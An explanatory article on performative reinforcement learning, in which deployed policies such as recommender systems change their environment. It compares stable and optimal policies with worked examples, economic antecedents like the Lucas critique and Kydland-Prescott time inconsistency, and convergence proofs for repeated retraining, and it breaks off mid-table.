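# Performative reinforcement learning: stable and optimal policies when a deployed system changes its users

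## What does it mean for a policy to change the environment it is trained on?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from trial and feedback to collect as much reward as possible over time. Textbook treatments assume that the rules governing how the environment responds to the agent's actions stay the same while it learns, though the agent may not know them. Performative reinforcement learning drops this assumption and studies what happens when deploying a policy (a rule for choosing actions) changes those rules. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) introduced the framework. Its main example is a recommender system, which can change both who uses a platform and how they use it. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) adds the example of traffic routing,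 where the advice given to drivers changes where congestion occurs.

Performative reinforcement learning grew out of earlier work on prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020, revised 2021) describes a bank that estimates a loan applicant's risk of default. If the estimate is high, the bank charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper calls such predictions performative. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the word to the philosophy of language, where it describes sentences like "I promise" that perform an act instead of reporting something. Decades earlier, economists had argued over the same difficulty in published forecasts. Once a policy affects the environment in which its owner judges it, "the best policy" has two meanings, which can refer to different policies.

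### The standard model

A reinforcement learning problem is usually modeled as a Markov decision process. On a video site that recommends one item at a time, the *state* s is what the system has on record about the present situation. In *RecoMind* (2025), a framework for recommendation at web scale, a session's first state contains a numerical summary of the user, the last few recommended items, and the user's feedback on them. The *action* a is the item the system shows next. The *transition probabilities* P(s′ | s, a) give the chance that showing item a in state s leads to state s′, and the *reward* r(s, a) is a number that the designers compute from feedback such as clicks or viewing time.

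The last ingredient is the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A reward k steps ahead counts γᵏ times as much as the same reward now, so a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

A *policy* π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its *value* is the expected discounted sum of rewards. Suppose a user is either on the site or has left permanently. The site can show a present user a familiar item or a new one, and either earns a reward of 1. The user stays with probability 0.9 after a familiar item and 0.5 after a new one. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, always showing familiar items has value 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), about 5.26, while always showing new ones has value 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.5), about 1.82.

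Much of the theory works with a different description of a policy, its *occupancy measure* d(s, a): the discounted frequency with which the policy visits each pair of state and action. The formula is

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(the pair at time t is s, a).

The factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies add up to 1. Mandal and colleagues leave it out in their 2023 paper, so their frequencies add up to 1/(1 − γ). In the small example, always showing familiar items gives the pair "present, familiar" a frequency of about 0.526, and the rest goes to the state "gone". The value is the sum of each frequency times its reward, divided by 1 − γ, which gives 0.526/0.1 = 5.26, as before.

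This second description turns the search for a good policy into a linear programme, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. The rewards appear only in the objective. The transitions appear only in the constraints, one for each state:

d(s) = (1 − γ) ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) d(s′, a′).

Here d(s) is the total frequency of state s, ρ(s) is the chance of starting there, and the sum runs over all pairs s′, a′. The equation holds because time spent in a state has to come from starting in it or arriving in it. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022) show in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* that the non-negative solutions of these equations are exactly the occupancy measures that some policy can achieve.

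### The environment map

In performative reinforcement learning, the decision process depends on the deployed policy: deploying π produces an environment M(π) with transition probabilities P_π and rewards r_π. The *environment map* is the function that takes π to the pair (P_π, r_π). The states, actions, discount factor and starting distribution do not change. Conventional reinforcement learning is the special case in which the map is constant, so every policy produces the same environment (Chen and Huang, 2025, *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*).

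An ordinary Markov decision process already lets actions affect people. If a viewer gets bored during an evening and the state records the boredom, the transition probabilities cover that change, so it is not performative. The environment map describes changes in the probabilities themselves. After months under some policy, viewers in the same recorded state, shown the same item, may stay or leave at different rates than before.

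A designer could try to turn the performative problem into ordinary reinforcement learning by enlarging the state. According to *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, a state must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. The recorded state of a performative environment usually leaves something out, such as the habits that viewers have formed. The designer could try to record those habits too, or treat each deployment as one action in a larger decision process. Perdomo and colleagues accept that any performative prediction problem can be framed this way, but object that such a general framing discards the structure that makes the problem tractable. The environment map keeps that structure by making the strong simplifying assumption that the environment responds immediately and has no memory, so the same policy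 always produces the same environment, whatever the site deployed before it.

### Stable and optimal policies

In performative reinforcement learning, a value depends on two policies instead of one, because the policy being played may differ from the policy that shaped the environment. V(π′; π) denotes the expected return of playing π′ in the environment that π has produced. The *performative value* of π is V(π; π), the expected return π earns after the environment has responded to it.

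Two definitions follow.

- A policy π is *performatively stable* if V(π; π) ≥ V(π′; π) for every policy π′. No other policy beats it in the environment it has produced.
- A policy π is *performatively optimal* if V(π; π) ≥ V(π′; π′) for every policy π′. No other policy has a higher performative value.

To test whether a policy is stable, we compare it with rival policies in the environment that the tested policy creates, ignoring how the rivals would change users. We include those changes when testing for optimality, by evaluating each policy in the environment it would create itself.

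The returns can be arranged in a grid with a row for each policy and a column for the environment each policy produces, so that the diagonal shows how each policy performs in its own environment. A policy is stable if its diagonal entry is the highest in its column, and optimal if that entry is the highest on the diagonal. In general, neither property implies the other. If every policy produces the same environment, all the columns are identical and the stable policies are exactly the optimal ones.

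### An example with one state and two actions

Mandal and colleagues show the difference with a decision process so simple that it has only one state. There are two actions, a and b, and a policy is just the probability θ of choosing a. The rewards depend on that probability:

- action a pays 1/2 − εθ;
- action b pays 1/2 + εθ.

The number ε, which is assumed to be below 1/4, measures how strongly the rewards respond to the policy. For example, a could be an unfamiliar video and b a familiar one. The more unfamiliar videos the site shows, the less special each one seems to users and the more they welcome familiar ones.

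If the policy always plays b, then θ = 0 and both actions give a reward of 1/2. No policy can then do better than 1/2 per step, so always playing b is stable. It is the only stable policy, because for any θ above zero b gives a higher reward than a, and the best response to the observed rewards is to always play b.

The performative value per step of a general θ is

θ(1/2 − εθ) + (1 − θ)(1/2 + εθ) = 1/2 + εθ − 2εθ².

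This is highest at θ = 1/4, where its derivative, ε − 4εθ, is zero and its value is 1/2 + ε/8. With ε = 0.2, the optimal policy earns 0.525 per step and the stable one earns 0.500. Over an endless run with γ = 0.9, the discounted totals are 5.25 and 5.00. The optimal policy earns only 0.45 on a quarter of its steps, but those steps raise the reward on the other three quarters to 0.55.

The grid for three of the policies, with ε = 0.2, gives the reward per step:

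| Policy played | Environment made by θ = 0 | Environment made by θ = 1/4 | Environment made by θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 (always b) | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.700 |
| θ = 1/4 | 0.500 | 0.525 | 0.600 |
| θ = 1 (always a) | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.300 |

Suppose a site has reached the optimum, θ = 1/4, and then uses *repeated retraining*, which means deploying a policy, collecting data from the changed environment, finding the best policy for those data as if the environment were fixed, deploying that policy, and repeating. In the data, a yields a reward of 0.45 and b yields 0.55, so the site drops a altogether and forecasts a reward of 0.55 per step (the middle column of the grid). Once the new policy is deployed, the environment moves to the first column and the reward is only 0.500, a loss of 0.025 per step instead of the 0.025 gain the engineers expected.

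The data then give the engineers no reason to go back. At θ = 0 the two actions are equally good, so a site that keeps its current policy when there is a tie will stay there. The engineers had estimated both rewards at θ = 1/4 correctly, but they had no estimate of how the rewards would change with the policy.

This constructed example shows that a stable policy need not be optimal and an optimal policy need not be stable. The loss in it is small (5 per cent), and it does not establish how large the gap can be in general. Chen and Huang call stable policies "suboptimal" throughout, which is fair as a warning but too strong as a description, because in some environments a stable policy is also optimal.

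Stability is much easier to check than optimality. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes the test for a predictive model, which is to collect data under current conditions, find the model that fits them best, and see whether the deployed model does as well. The paper compares a stable point to an echo chamber, where nothing one hears challenges what one already believes. Certifying an optimum requires knowing how every alternative would perform in the environment it would produce, and data from the present environment generally do not contain that information.

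### What changing transitions add

For predictors, the counterpart of the environment map is the *distribution map*, which maps each model to the data that result from deploying it, and the counterpart of performative value is the *performative risk*, the model's expected loss on those data. Perdomo and colleagues defined stable and optimal models in these terms and proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and the data depend weakly enough on the model. One might expect the same proof to work for policies, with rewards in place of losses.

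Changes in the transitions are harder to handle than changes in the rewards, because the transitions appear in the constraints of the linear programme above. In the earlier example, the user stays with probability 0.9 after a familiar item. Suppose that wide use of the "always familiar" policy wears people out, so that this probability falls to 0.8. The discounted share of time that the user is present under that policy then falls from 0.526 to 0.1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or about 0.357. No other policy can do better, because new items are even less likely to keep the user, so the old occupancy measure is no longer feasible.

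Each round of retraining in performative reinforcement learning changes the set of achievable occupancy measures, whereas in performative prediction the set of available models stays fixed as the data change. Mandal and colleagues therefore could not simply apply the earlier results on prediction. Their convergence proof uses the dual of the linear programme (an equivalent problem in which the transitions appear in the objective) and adds a quadratic penalty on the occupancy measure.

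A second difficulty is that a recommender collects data about its new environment only from the items it shows. A bank that has collected outcomes under one model, by contrast, can compute how any other model would have scored on those same outcomes. In the one-state example, a site that always plays b gets no observations of a, so it cannot confirm from its own records that its policy is stable. Mandal and colleagues handle this by assuming that the behaviour that generates the data overlaps sufficiently with the behaviour the learner wants to evaluate, a common assumption in work on learning from fixed datasets.

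### The optimal policy as a commitment

Both kinds of policy have close counterparts in game theory. In a *Stackelberg game*, which economists first used to study competing firms, a leader moves first and followers respond after seeing its move. A sensible leader chooses its move by working out how followers would respond to each option. Chen and Huang describe a recommender system as the leader and its users as the followers. Perdomo and colleagues show that when a bank's applicants adjust their financial records to suit its credit model, the bank's best move as leader is the performatively optimal model.

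The leader's position is valuable because the leader can commit to a policy. At θ = 1/4 in the example, the site could earn 0.55 instead of 0.525 by switching to b if users kept behaving as before. But users will change their behavior in response, so the optimal policy requires the site to keep passing up a switch that looks like an improvement in its own data. A site that repeatedly retrains never makes this commitment, because each time it adopts whichever policy looks best on its current data.

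A stable policy is closer to a *Nash equilibrium*, in which each player's choice is best given what the others are doing. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), by Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues, defines a game whose equilibria correspond exactly to the stable predictions. One player chooses the prediction, and the other is rewarded for matching the outcome that the prediction brings about. Kehrenberg and colleagues also call the leader's solution a Nash equilibrium, which is right only if the follower's "choice" means its whole rule for responding to any move. If it means the response actually made, the leader at θ = 1/4 would do better by switching.

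The comparison with Stackelberg games is limited because work on those games usually derives the follower's response from a utility function, while Mandal and colleagues do not explain the response. Their environment map can represent calculation, habit, fatigue or a traffic jam. The framework therefore applies to recommender systems whose users are not playing any game with the site. But a learner trying to find the optimal policy cannot deduce users' responses from their preferences, and has to learn them another way, for instance by deploying policies and observing what users do.

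## How did economics meet this problem before machine learning?

In the 1920s the Harvard Economic Service forecast the American economy from the movements of three curves. Oskar Morgenstern, an Austrian economist who had spent time at Harvard, attacked such forecasts in a 1928 book. He thought the economy was too complex to repeat itself in regular patterns, but he also had an objection that better statistics could not answer. According to Walter Friedman's *Fortune Tellers* (2014), a history of early forecasting, Morgenstern held that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure". He compared the forecaster and the public to Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, each trying to guess what the other will do, and thought the problem gets worse when more than two people are guessing.

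The sociologist Robert Merton described the opposite case in a 1948 essay. He defined a *self-fulfilling prophecy* as a belief that is false at first and becomes true because people act on it. His best-known example is a sound bank that fails after a rumor of insolvency leads depositors to withdraw their money. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, traces the difference between the two cases to whether people try to do the opposite of what they expect others to do, or the same. A forecast of heavy traffic keeps some drivers off the road because they try to do the opposite of other drivers, while a forecast of a bank run helps to start one because depositors do what they expect other depositors to do.

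Morgenstern's conclusion does not follow from his premise. A forecast can change the outcome and still be right if the forecaster has allowed for the change.

### When a public forecast can come true

Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani made this reply precise in a 1954 paper on market prices, and Herbert Simon did the same that year in a paper on elections. Simon considered voters who read a forecast and then switch to the likely winner (a bandwagon effect) or to the likely loser (an underdog effect). Let x be the published forecast of a candidate's share of the vote, from 0 to 1, and let R(x) be the share the candidate gets after publication. The forecast comes true if R(x) = x.

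Simon's argument for one dimension uses the difference g(x) = R(x) − x. Because a vote share must lie between 0 and 1, g(0) = R(0) is at least zero and g(1) = R(1) − 1 is at most zero. If R is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the vote jump, then g is continuous too. A continuous function that starts at or above zero and ends at or below zero must equal zero somewhere along the way, so R(x) = x for some x from 0 to 1. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate this with a pencil line drawn from the left edge of a square to the right edge, which has to touch the diagonal. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the result to several quantities at once.

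Suppose a candidate would win 60 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and a published forecast lowers that share by a fifth of a point for each point it is above 50. A forecast of 60 per cent then leads to a vote share of 58 per cent, a forecast of 58 leads to 58.4, and a forecast of 58⅓ leads to exactly 58⅓.

The theorem guarantees that a correct forecast exists but gives no method for finding it. Palacio-Vera objects that the forecaster would have to know the whole function R, including how far the public believes forecasts, and might never learn it. Continuity can also fail. If enough of the candidate's supporters stay at home whenever the forecast reaches 50, the result might be 60 after any forecast below 50 and 40 after any forecast of 50 or more, so no forecast comes true. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved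 economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data.

A more recent answer allows the forecaster to randomize. In the example with the jump, a forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between 49.9 and 50 gets results of 60 and 40 respectively. The average forecast is then almost equal to the average result, although each forecast misses by about ten points. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a learner can efficiently find forecasts that are right on average, both overall and within many groups of people, by publishing forecasts and observing the outcomes. The learner doesn't need to know how outcomes respond to forecasts, and the response can be arbitrarily abrupt. The theorem assumes only that outcomes are bounded and that forecasts affect outcomes without affecting the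 characteristics used to make the forecasts.

Perdomo also shows that a forecast that comes true can be the worst one available. In an extreme case, an event's probability always equals the published forecast p. Every forecast is then correct as a probability, and also performatively stable, because no other forecast would fit the resulting data better. But the expected squared error is p(1 − p), which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and largest, at 1/4, when p = 1/2. Morgenstern and his critics had argued about whether forecasts could be accurate, but had not asked which of several accurate forecasts a forecaster should prefer.

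### The Lucas critique

By the 1970s economists were using large statistical models to advise governments as well as to forecast. In such a model, next year's economy depends on this year's economy, policy, random shocks and fixed numbers estimated from past data, such as the share of an extra dollar that households spend. To compare two policies, economists ran the model once under each policy, using the same estimated numbers both times.

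In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that this comparison was invalid. The estimated numbers summarize people's decisions, which depend partly on the policy they expect. If the policy changes, their best decisions change, and so do the numbers.

One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. The standard method treated any credit as permanent, but a firm that expects the credit to end soon has a strong reason to buy now. With a cost of capital of 14 per cent and depreciation of 15 per cent a year, Lucas calculated that switching on a frequent but always brief credit could increase the capital firms want by about seven times as much as switching on a permanent one. For a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one, the increase was about 4.5 times as large. The credit is the same size in each case, so the difference comes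 entirely from what firms expect to happen to it.

Another example is the *Phillips curve*, the observed tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. In Lucas's version, sellers see the price of their own product but cannot tell at once whether it has risen because their product is in demand or because all prices are rising. They therefore produce more when inflation is higher than they expected:

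output = normal output + k × (inflation − expected inflation), with k above zero.

While inflation averages 2 per cent, people expect 2 per cent, and an economist who plots output against inflation finds a reliable upward slope. If that slope, k, is 0.5, output is one unit above normal in a year of 4 per cent inflation. But if the government tries to keep output there by making 4 per cent the average, people come to expect 4 per cent and output returns to normal. The slope also shrinks if the government makes the general price level more erratic, because sellers learn to give less weight to a rise in their own price.

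Lucas did not deny that the models forecast well. Forecasters ignored most data from before 1947, refitted their equations often and corrected them for recent errors, and he thought these habits sensible for predicting the next few quarters. But he argued that accurate short-term forecasts are no evidence that the models can predict what would happen under a different policy. Repeated retraining (redeploying whatever policy looks best on the latest data) relies on the same habits, so his warning applies to it too.

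His remedy was to estimate how the numbers depend on the policy rule. He thought this was possible only when the public knows and understands the rule, because otherwise economists cannot tell what people expect. Governments that want to forecast how citizens will respond must therefore "take the latter into their confidence".

### Consistent and optimal plans

A year later, Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) showed that a policymaker can go wrong even with a correct understanding of the economy. Suppose a government would rather have nobody live on a flood plain, but would build dams if people did. People know this and build houses there, so the government builds the dams. Each decision is the best one at the time, but together they lead to the outcome the government wanted to avoid.

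The argument needs only two periods. The government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, the public makes decisions x₁ and x₂, and S measures how good the result is for society. The public's first decision x₁ depends on the policy it expects in the second period. When that period arrives, x₁ has already happened, so a government that does its best from there chooses π₂ to satisfy

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0.

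Kydland and Prescott call a plan chosen in this way *consistent*. The optimal plan has to satisfy a condition with one more term on the left:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)].

The extra term measures how the prospect of π₂ changes what people do beforehand. It is zero only if people do not respond to that prospect or their response does not affect S. In general, then, the government will later want to abandon the optimal plan, a problem economists call *time inconsistency*.

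A consistent policy corresponds to a performatively stable one, meaning that no other policy does better in the environment it has produced. An optimal plan corresponds to a performatively optimal policy. Kydland and Prescott define a consistent rule over an infinite horizon as a fixed point, where if people expect the rule to be followed in future, it is also the best rule to follow now.

### Inflation as repeated retraining

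Their main application, inflation and unemployment, becomes an exact case of repeated retraining once we give it numbers. Let p be inflation and e expected inflation, both in per cent, and let unemployment be 5 − (p − e). The policymaker wants both inflation and unemployment to be low and has the loss

½ [p² + (5 − p + e)²].

People expect whatever inflation the policymaker chose last time. The policymaker takes this expectation, e, as fixed and minimizes the loss by setting its derivative, p − (5 − p + e), to zero. The best response is therefore p = (5 + e)/2. Starting from e = 0, the rounds go as follows.

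| Round | Expected inflation | Inflation chosen | Unemployment | Loss in this round | Loss once people expect this inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 15.63 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 14.06 | 19.53 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 4.375 | 4.375 | 19.14 | 22.07 |
| Limit | 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 25 |

Each round halves the distance between inflation and 5 per cent, which is the only stable policy. In the limit, people correctly expect 5 per cent inflation, and unemployment is back at 5 per cent. When people expect the inflation they get, the loss of any policy is ½(p² + 25). The optimal policy is therefore zero inflation, with a loss of 12.5, half the loss that retraining leads to.

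At the stable point, every alternative looks worse in the policymaker's data. With e = 5, unemployment is 10 − p. Moving inflation to 4 or 6 would raise the loss from 25 to 26, and cutting it to zero would raise unemployment to 10 per cent and double the loss to 50. That forecast is correct for the first round. From the second round on, people expect zero inflation and the loss is only 12.5. But a policymaker who uses the new data will then predict a loss of 6.25 at inflation of 2.5, and will start raising inflation again.

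Kydland and Prescott concede that if expectations followed past prices mechanically, as they do in this example, a planner could use ordinary control theory to find the best path. A planner who knew about the one-round lag and discounted later losses by a factor of γ per round would settle at inflation of 5(1 − γ), or 0.5 per cent when γ = 0.9. But Kydland and Prescott reject the assumption because people also look ahead. If the public can work out how the policymaker reasons, it expects 5 per cent inflation at once, and the economy reaches the bad outcome without retraining.

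Kydland and Prescott also simulated retraining, using a model of the investment tax credit. In each round, an economist estimates how firms invest, the government chooses the best policy assuming that firms will keep investing that way, and firms adapt. The process usually converged to a consistent policy, but whenever it did, they found a simple rule that performed better, typically by a substantial amount. In one case, the first two rounds improved the economy, but performance then deteriorated until it was clearly worse than if the government had never varied the credit. In another, the process did not converge, and the economy fluctuated more with every round. These were a few numerical examples on an invented economy, but they show that economists had observed both convergence to an inferior policy and failure to converge more than forty years before the term "performative prediction"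 was coined.

### Self-confirming equilibria and escapes

Thomas Sargent's *The Conquest of American Inflation* (1999) models a government that does not know that expectations matter. The government fits a Phillips curve to past data, chooses the inflation rate that looks best on that curve, and refits the curve as new data arrive. This process settles at a *self-confirming equilibrium*, a term from game theory for a situation in which everyone's beliefs agree with everything they observe but may be wrong about what they never observe. In the numerical example, suppose people expect 5 per cent inflation and actual inflation differs from that by small random amounts. A regression of unemployment on inflation then gives the line 10 − p, which fits perfectly. The government wrongly believes that the line would stay the same if average inflation changed.

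Self-confirming equilibrium is a slightly weaker condition than performative stability. A video site is in a self-confirming equilibrium if it shows only familiar videos because its operators wrongly believe that viewers dislike new ones. But its policy is not performatively stable if new videos would do better with its current viewers.

Sargent also found that such a government does not always stay at the resting point. If it gives recent data more weight than old data, a run of chance shocks can make the trade-off between inflation and unemployment look weaker. The government then lowers inflation a little, the public comes to expect less inflation, and unemployment does not rise. The new data make the trade-off look weaker still, and inflation drops quickly to near zero. Sargent calls this an *escape*, and he offered it as one possible explanation of the fall in American inflation in the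 1980s. The escape does not last, because random variation around the new, lower expectations reveals the short-run trade-off again and the government slowly drifts back. The table above cannot show escapes because it contains no noise. A real system that retrains on recent, noisy data could leave a stable policy and later return to it without anyone intending it to.

### Reflexivity and kinds of performativity

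In *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987), the investor George Soros made a related argument about financial markets. People try to understand a market and change it by acting on what they believe, so beliefs and facts keep affecting each other. He called this *reflexivity*. For example, when banks lend against property, the loans raise property prices, which makes the loans look safer and encourages more lending, until the process reverses. Soros emphasizes booms and busts, while the fixed-point theorems of 1954 cover only fixed points. But he gives no response function and no condition for telling whether a feedback loop converges or diverges, so it is hard to say what his theory rules out.

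The sociologist Donald MacKenzie distinguished several degrees to which economic theories influence markets. De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, summarize three of them. Performativity is *generic* if people merely use a model, *effective* if using it changes what they do, and *Barnesian* (after the sociologist Barry Barnes) if its use makes the world more like the model. The standard example of Barnesian performativity is the Black–Scholes formula for pricing options, because market prices moved closer to the formula after traders adopted it. MacKenzie also described *counterperformativity*, in which use makes a model less accurate. After the crash of October 1987, to which trading strategies derived from the same theory may have contributed, a lasting gap opened between option prices and the formula.

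In the terms of performative prediction, effective performativity means that the distribution map is not constant. MacKenzie's last two kinds add a direction, which the usual measure of sensitivity leaves out. That measure is the most the data can change per unit of change in the model, so it can be equally large for a forecast that confirms itself and one that undermines itself. His categories do not measure strength, however, and finding out which one applied took historical research on a particular market.

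### What machine learning changes, and where the analogy fails

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner list three differences between the economic theory of the 1950s and performative prediction. First, economists studied one central forecast of one aggregate, whereas a platform makes a separate prediction for each person, and the population changes through many individual reactions. Second, those reactions can alter people's recorded characteristics as well as the outcome. Third, a machine-learning model comes from a limited class, which may contain no perfect predictor. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner attribute the distinction between stable and optimal models to this limited class. That is right if the prediction fully determines the outcome, because a perfect forecast then has no error and is optimal as well as stable. But the distinction can also arise without a limit on the class. In the example of the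 event whose probability equals the forecast, stable forecasts range from the best possible to the worst.

The approaches also differ in what the designer needs to know. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon imagined a forecaster who could in principle write down the response, and Lucas wanted economists to derive it from people's goals and constraints. Repeated retraining needs no such derivation. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that two rounds are enough to compute where retraining will end when each new model is a linear function of the last plus a constant. In the inflation example, which has this form, the first three values are 0, 2.5 and 3.75. The second step is half the first, so the strength of the feedback is 0.5. The constant is 2.5, the value that follows 0, so the stable point is 2.5/(1 − 0.5) = 5.

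In this case the calculation only takes the policymaker to the inferior policy sooner. The policymaker still lacks what Lucas asked for, a way to judge policies that nobody has tried. But the last column of the table suggests that a full structural model may not be necessary. A policymaker who held each inflation rate until expectations caught up would record losses of 15.63, 19.53 and 22.07, and could conclude, without any theory of why, that lower inflation is better. A platform can run many more such trials than a central bank can, although it has to accept the losses from the bad ones and wait for users to adjust.

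Structural models also have difficulties. Herschel Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, reports that Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon found Lucas's strategy open to his own critique. If people form expectations about policy, they should also form expectations about changes of policy rule, including changes that economists recommend. An analysis that treats the new rule as a complete surprise omits those expectations.

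The environment map avoids this regress by assuming that the response depends only on the policy deployed. This assumption fits inflation poorly, because the same policy can have different effects depending on whether the government announced it and whether anyone believed the announcement, which Lucas thought essential. It is more plausible for viewers who form habits around what a site shows them without considering what it will show next year. A site whose users only react could avoid the inferior stable policy by learning how they react. But Kydland and Prescott's policymaker may already know how the public reacts and still end up at 5 per cent, because the public expects it to give in to temptation later. It needs a way to bind itself, and they suggest that a legislature could set the rules for monetary policy in law, with any change taking effect only after two years.

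## When does repeated retraining converge to a stable policy?

Kydland and Prescott's simulated retraining converged in some cases and fluctuated more with every round in others. For predictive models, Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining always converges under a certain condition. Their argument is hard to extend to policies, and the best-known attempt leaves a gap.

### The theorem for predictions

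Let θ be the parameters of a model and ℓ(z; θ) its loss on a data point z. Deploying θ produces a distribution of data, and retraining on those data gives a new model G(θ), which minimizes the expected loss over that distribution. The theorem makes three assumptions.

- The loss is *m-strongly convex*. It curves upward so steeply that, at a distance x from the best model, its slope is at least mx.
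- The loss is *β-smooth*. Its gradient (the slope with respect to each parameter) changes by at most β per unit of change in the model or in the data point.
- The data are *ε-sensitive*. Changing the model by one unit moves the distribution by at most ε in earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance that probability must travel to turn one distribution into another.

Then for any two deployed models θ and θ′,

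‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/m) ‖θ − θ′‖.

The proof is short. Write g for G(θ) and g′ for G(θ′).

1. On the data from θ, the best model is g. Strong convexity therefore implies that the expected loss falls at a rate of at least m‖g − g′‖ as one starts at g′ and moves toward g.
2. On the data from θ′, the best model is g′, so the same move does not reduce the loss at all. The whole slope in step 1 must come from the difference between the two sets of data.
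3. Sensitivity limits that difference to ε‖θ − θ′‖, and smoothness limits its effect on the slope to β times as much.
4. So m‖g − g′‖ is at most εβ‖θ − θ′‖, and dividing by m gives the result.

If εβ/m is below 1, retraining is a contraction, meaning that each round multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/m. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees exactly one stable model, and retraining approaches it from any starting point. With a factor of 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to the stable model about a thousandfold, while with 0.9 the same reduction takes 66 rounds.

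The inflation example from the previous section shows where the factor comes from. The gradient of the policymaker's loss is 2p − 5 − e, where p is inflation and e is expected inflation. The gradient changes by 2 per unit of p, so m = 2, and by 1 per unit of e. Expectations follow inflation one for one, so ε = 1. The proof uses smoothness only in step 3, where the data change, so the relevant β is 1 and the factor is 0.5, which matches the halving in the table. The theorem as stated would not guarantee convergence here, because its β also covers changes in the model and would be 2.

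Repeated retraining can fail to converge if any one of the three assumptions is dropped. Suppose the loss is βyθ, which is linear in θ and so not strongly convex, with θ between −1 and 1 and the outcome y equal to εθ. If θ is positive, y is positive and the loss is minimized at θ = −1. That makes y negative, which moves the minimum to θ = 1. Retraining alternates between the two forever, however small ε is, although θ = 0 is stable. A strongly convex loss with a kink can alternate in the same way, because a small change in the data can move its minimum a long way. With the squared loss (y − θ)² and y = 1 + εθ, each round replaces θ with 1 + εθ. This converges if ε is below 1, but at ε = 1 there is no stable model, and above 1 the models diverge.

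The condition is therefore the weakest that guarantees convergence for every problem with given values of m, β and ε, but a particular problem may converge without meeting it. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that scores 18,357 loan applicants, who adjust three of their ten recorded features to look safer. Only one of the sensitivities they tried, 0.01, met the theorem's condition for full retraining. None met the stricter condition for *repeated gradient descent*, in which the bank takes one small step toward a better model each round. Gradient descent still converged at the lower sensitivities, though it diverged at the higher ones.

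Gradient descent with sufficiently small steps contracts whenever ε < m/β, because strong convexity pulls two models together at a rate of at least m, while the shift in the data pushes them apart at a rate of at most εβ. Perdomo and colleagues had asked whether gradient descent needs the stricter condition, which tends to ε < m/(β + m) as the steps shrink, and this argument shows that it does not.

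### Stable policies exist more often than retraining finds them

Mandal and colleagues look for a stable occupancy measure d, one that is optimal in the environment it produces. The rest of this section uses their scaling, in which the frequencies d(s, a) add up to 1/(1 − γ) and Σ d(s, a) r(s, a) is the total discounted reward.

They assume that a change in d changes the rewards by at most ε_r times as much and the transition probabilities by at most ε_p times as much, all measured in Euclidean distance. This rules out more than a slight reaction from the environment when a site reverses its behavior in a rarely visited state, because that reversal hardly changes d.

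A stable occupancy measure exists whenever ε_r and ε_p are finite. The proof uses Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's to cases where the best reply may be a set instead of a single point. The theorem requires each set of best replies to be non-empty and convex, and the sets must not jump as d changes. The sets are non-empty because a fixed environment always has an optimal policy. They are convex because the reward and the constraints are linear in d, so a mixture of two optimal occupancy measures is also optimal. The sensitivity assumption rules out jumps.

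Existence does not imply that retraining gets there. A linear objective has no curvature, so m = 0, and a tiny change in rewards can switch the best reply from one action to another. Mandal and colleagues therefore subtract a quadratic penalty, so that each round of retraining maximizes

Σ d(s, a) r(s, a) − (λ/2) Σ d(s, a)²

over the occupancy measures that are feasible under the current transitions. The penalty is smallest when visits are spread evenly over all states and actions. The objective is now strongly concave with m = λ.

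### When only the rewards change

Completing the square shows that the solution to the penalized problem is the feasible occupancy measure closest to the point r/λ. If the transitions never change, the feasible set is fixed and convex, and projecting two points onto it never increases the distance between them. One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between two occupancy measures by at most ε_r/λ, so retraining is guaranteed to converge for any λ above ε_r.

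In the one-state example from the first section, θ is the probability of action a, and a change in θ changes each reward by 0.2 times as much. With γ = 0.9, ε_r is 0.02. Each round of penalized retraining replaces θ with 1/2 − (0.02/λ)θ, or with zero if that value is negative.

| λ | Factor per round | Where retraining ends | Reward forgone in that environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | alternates between θ = 0 and θ = 0.5 | – |
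| 0.04 | 0.5 | θ = 0.333 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | θ = 0.455 | 0.83 |
| 4,800 | 0.000004 | θ = 0.500 | 1.00 |

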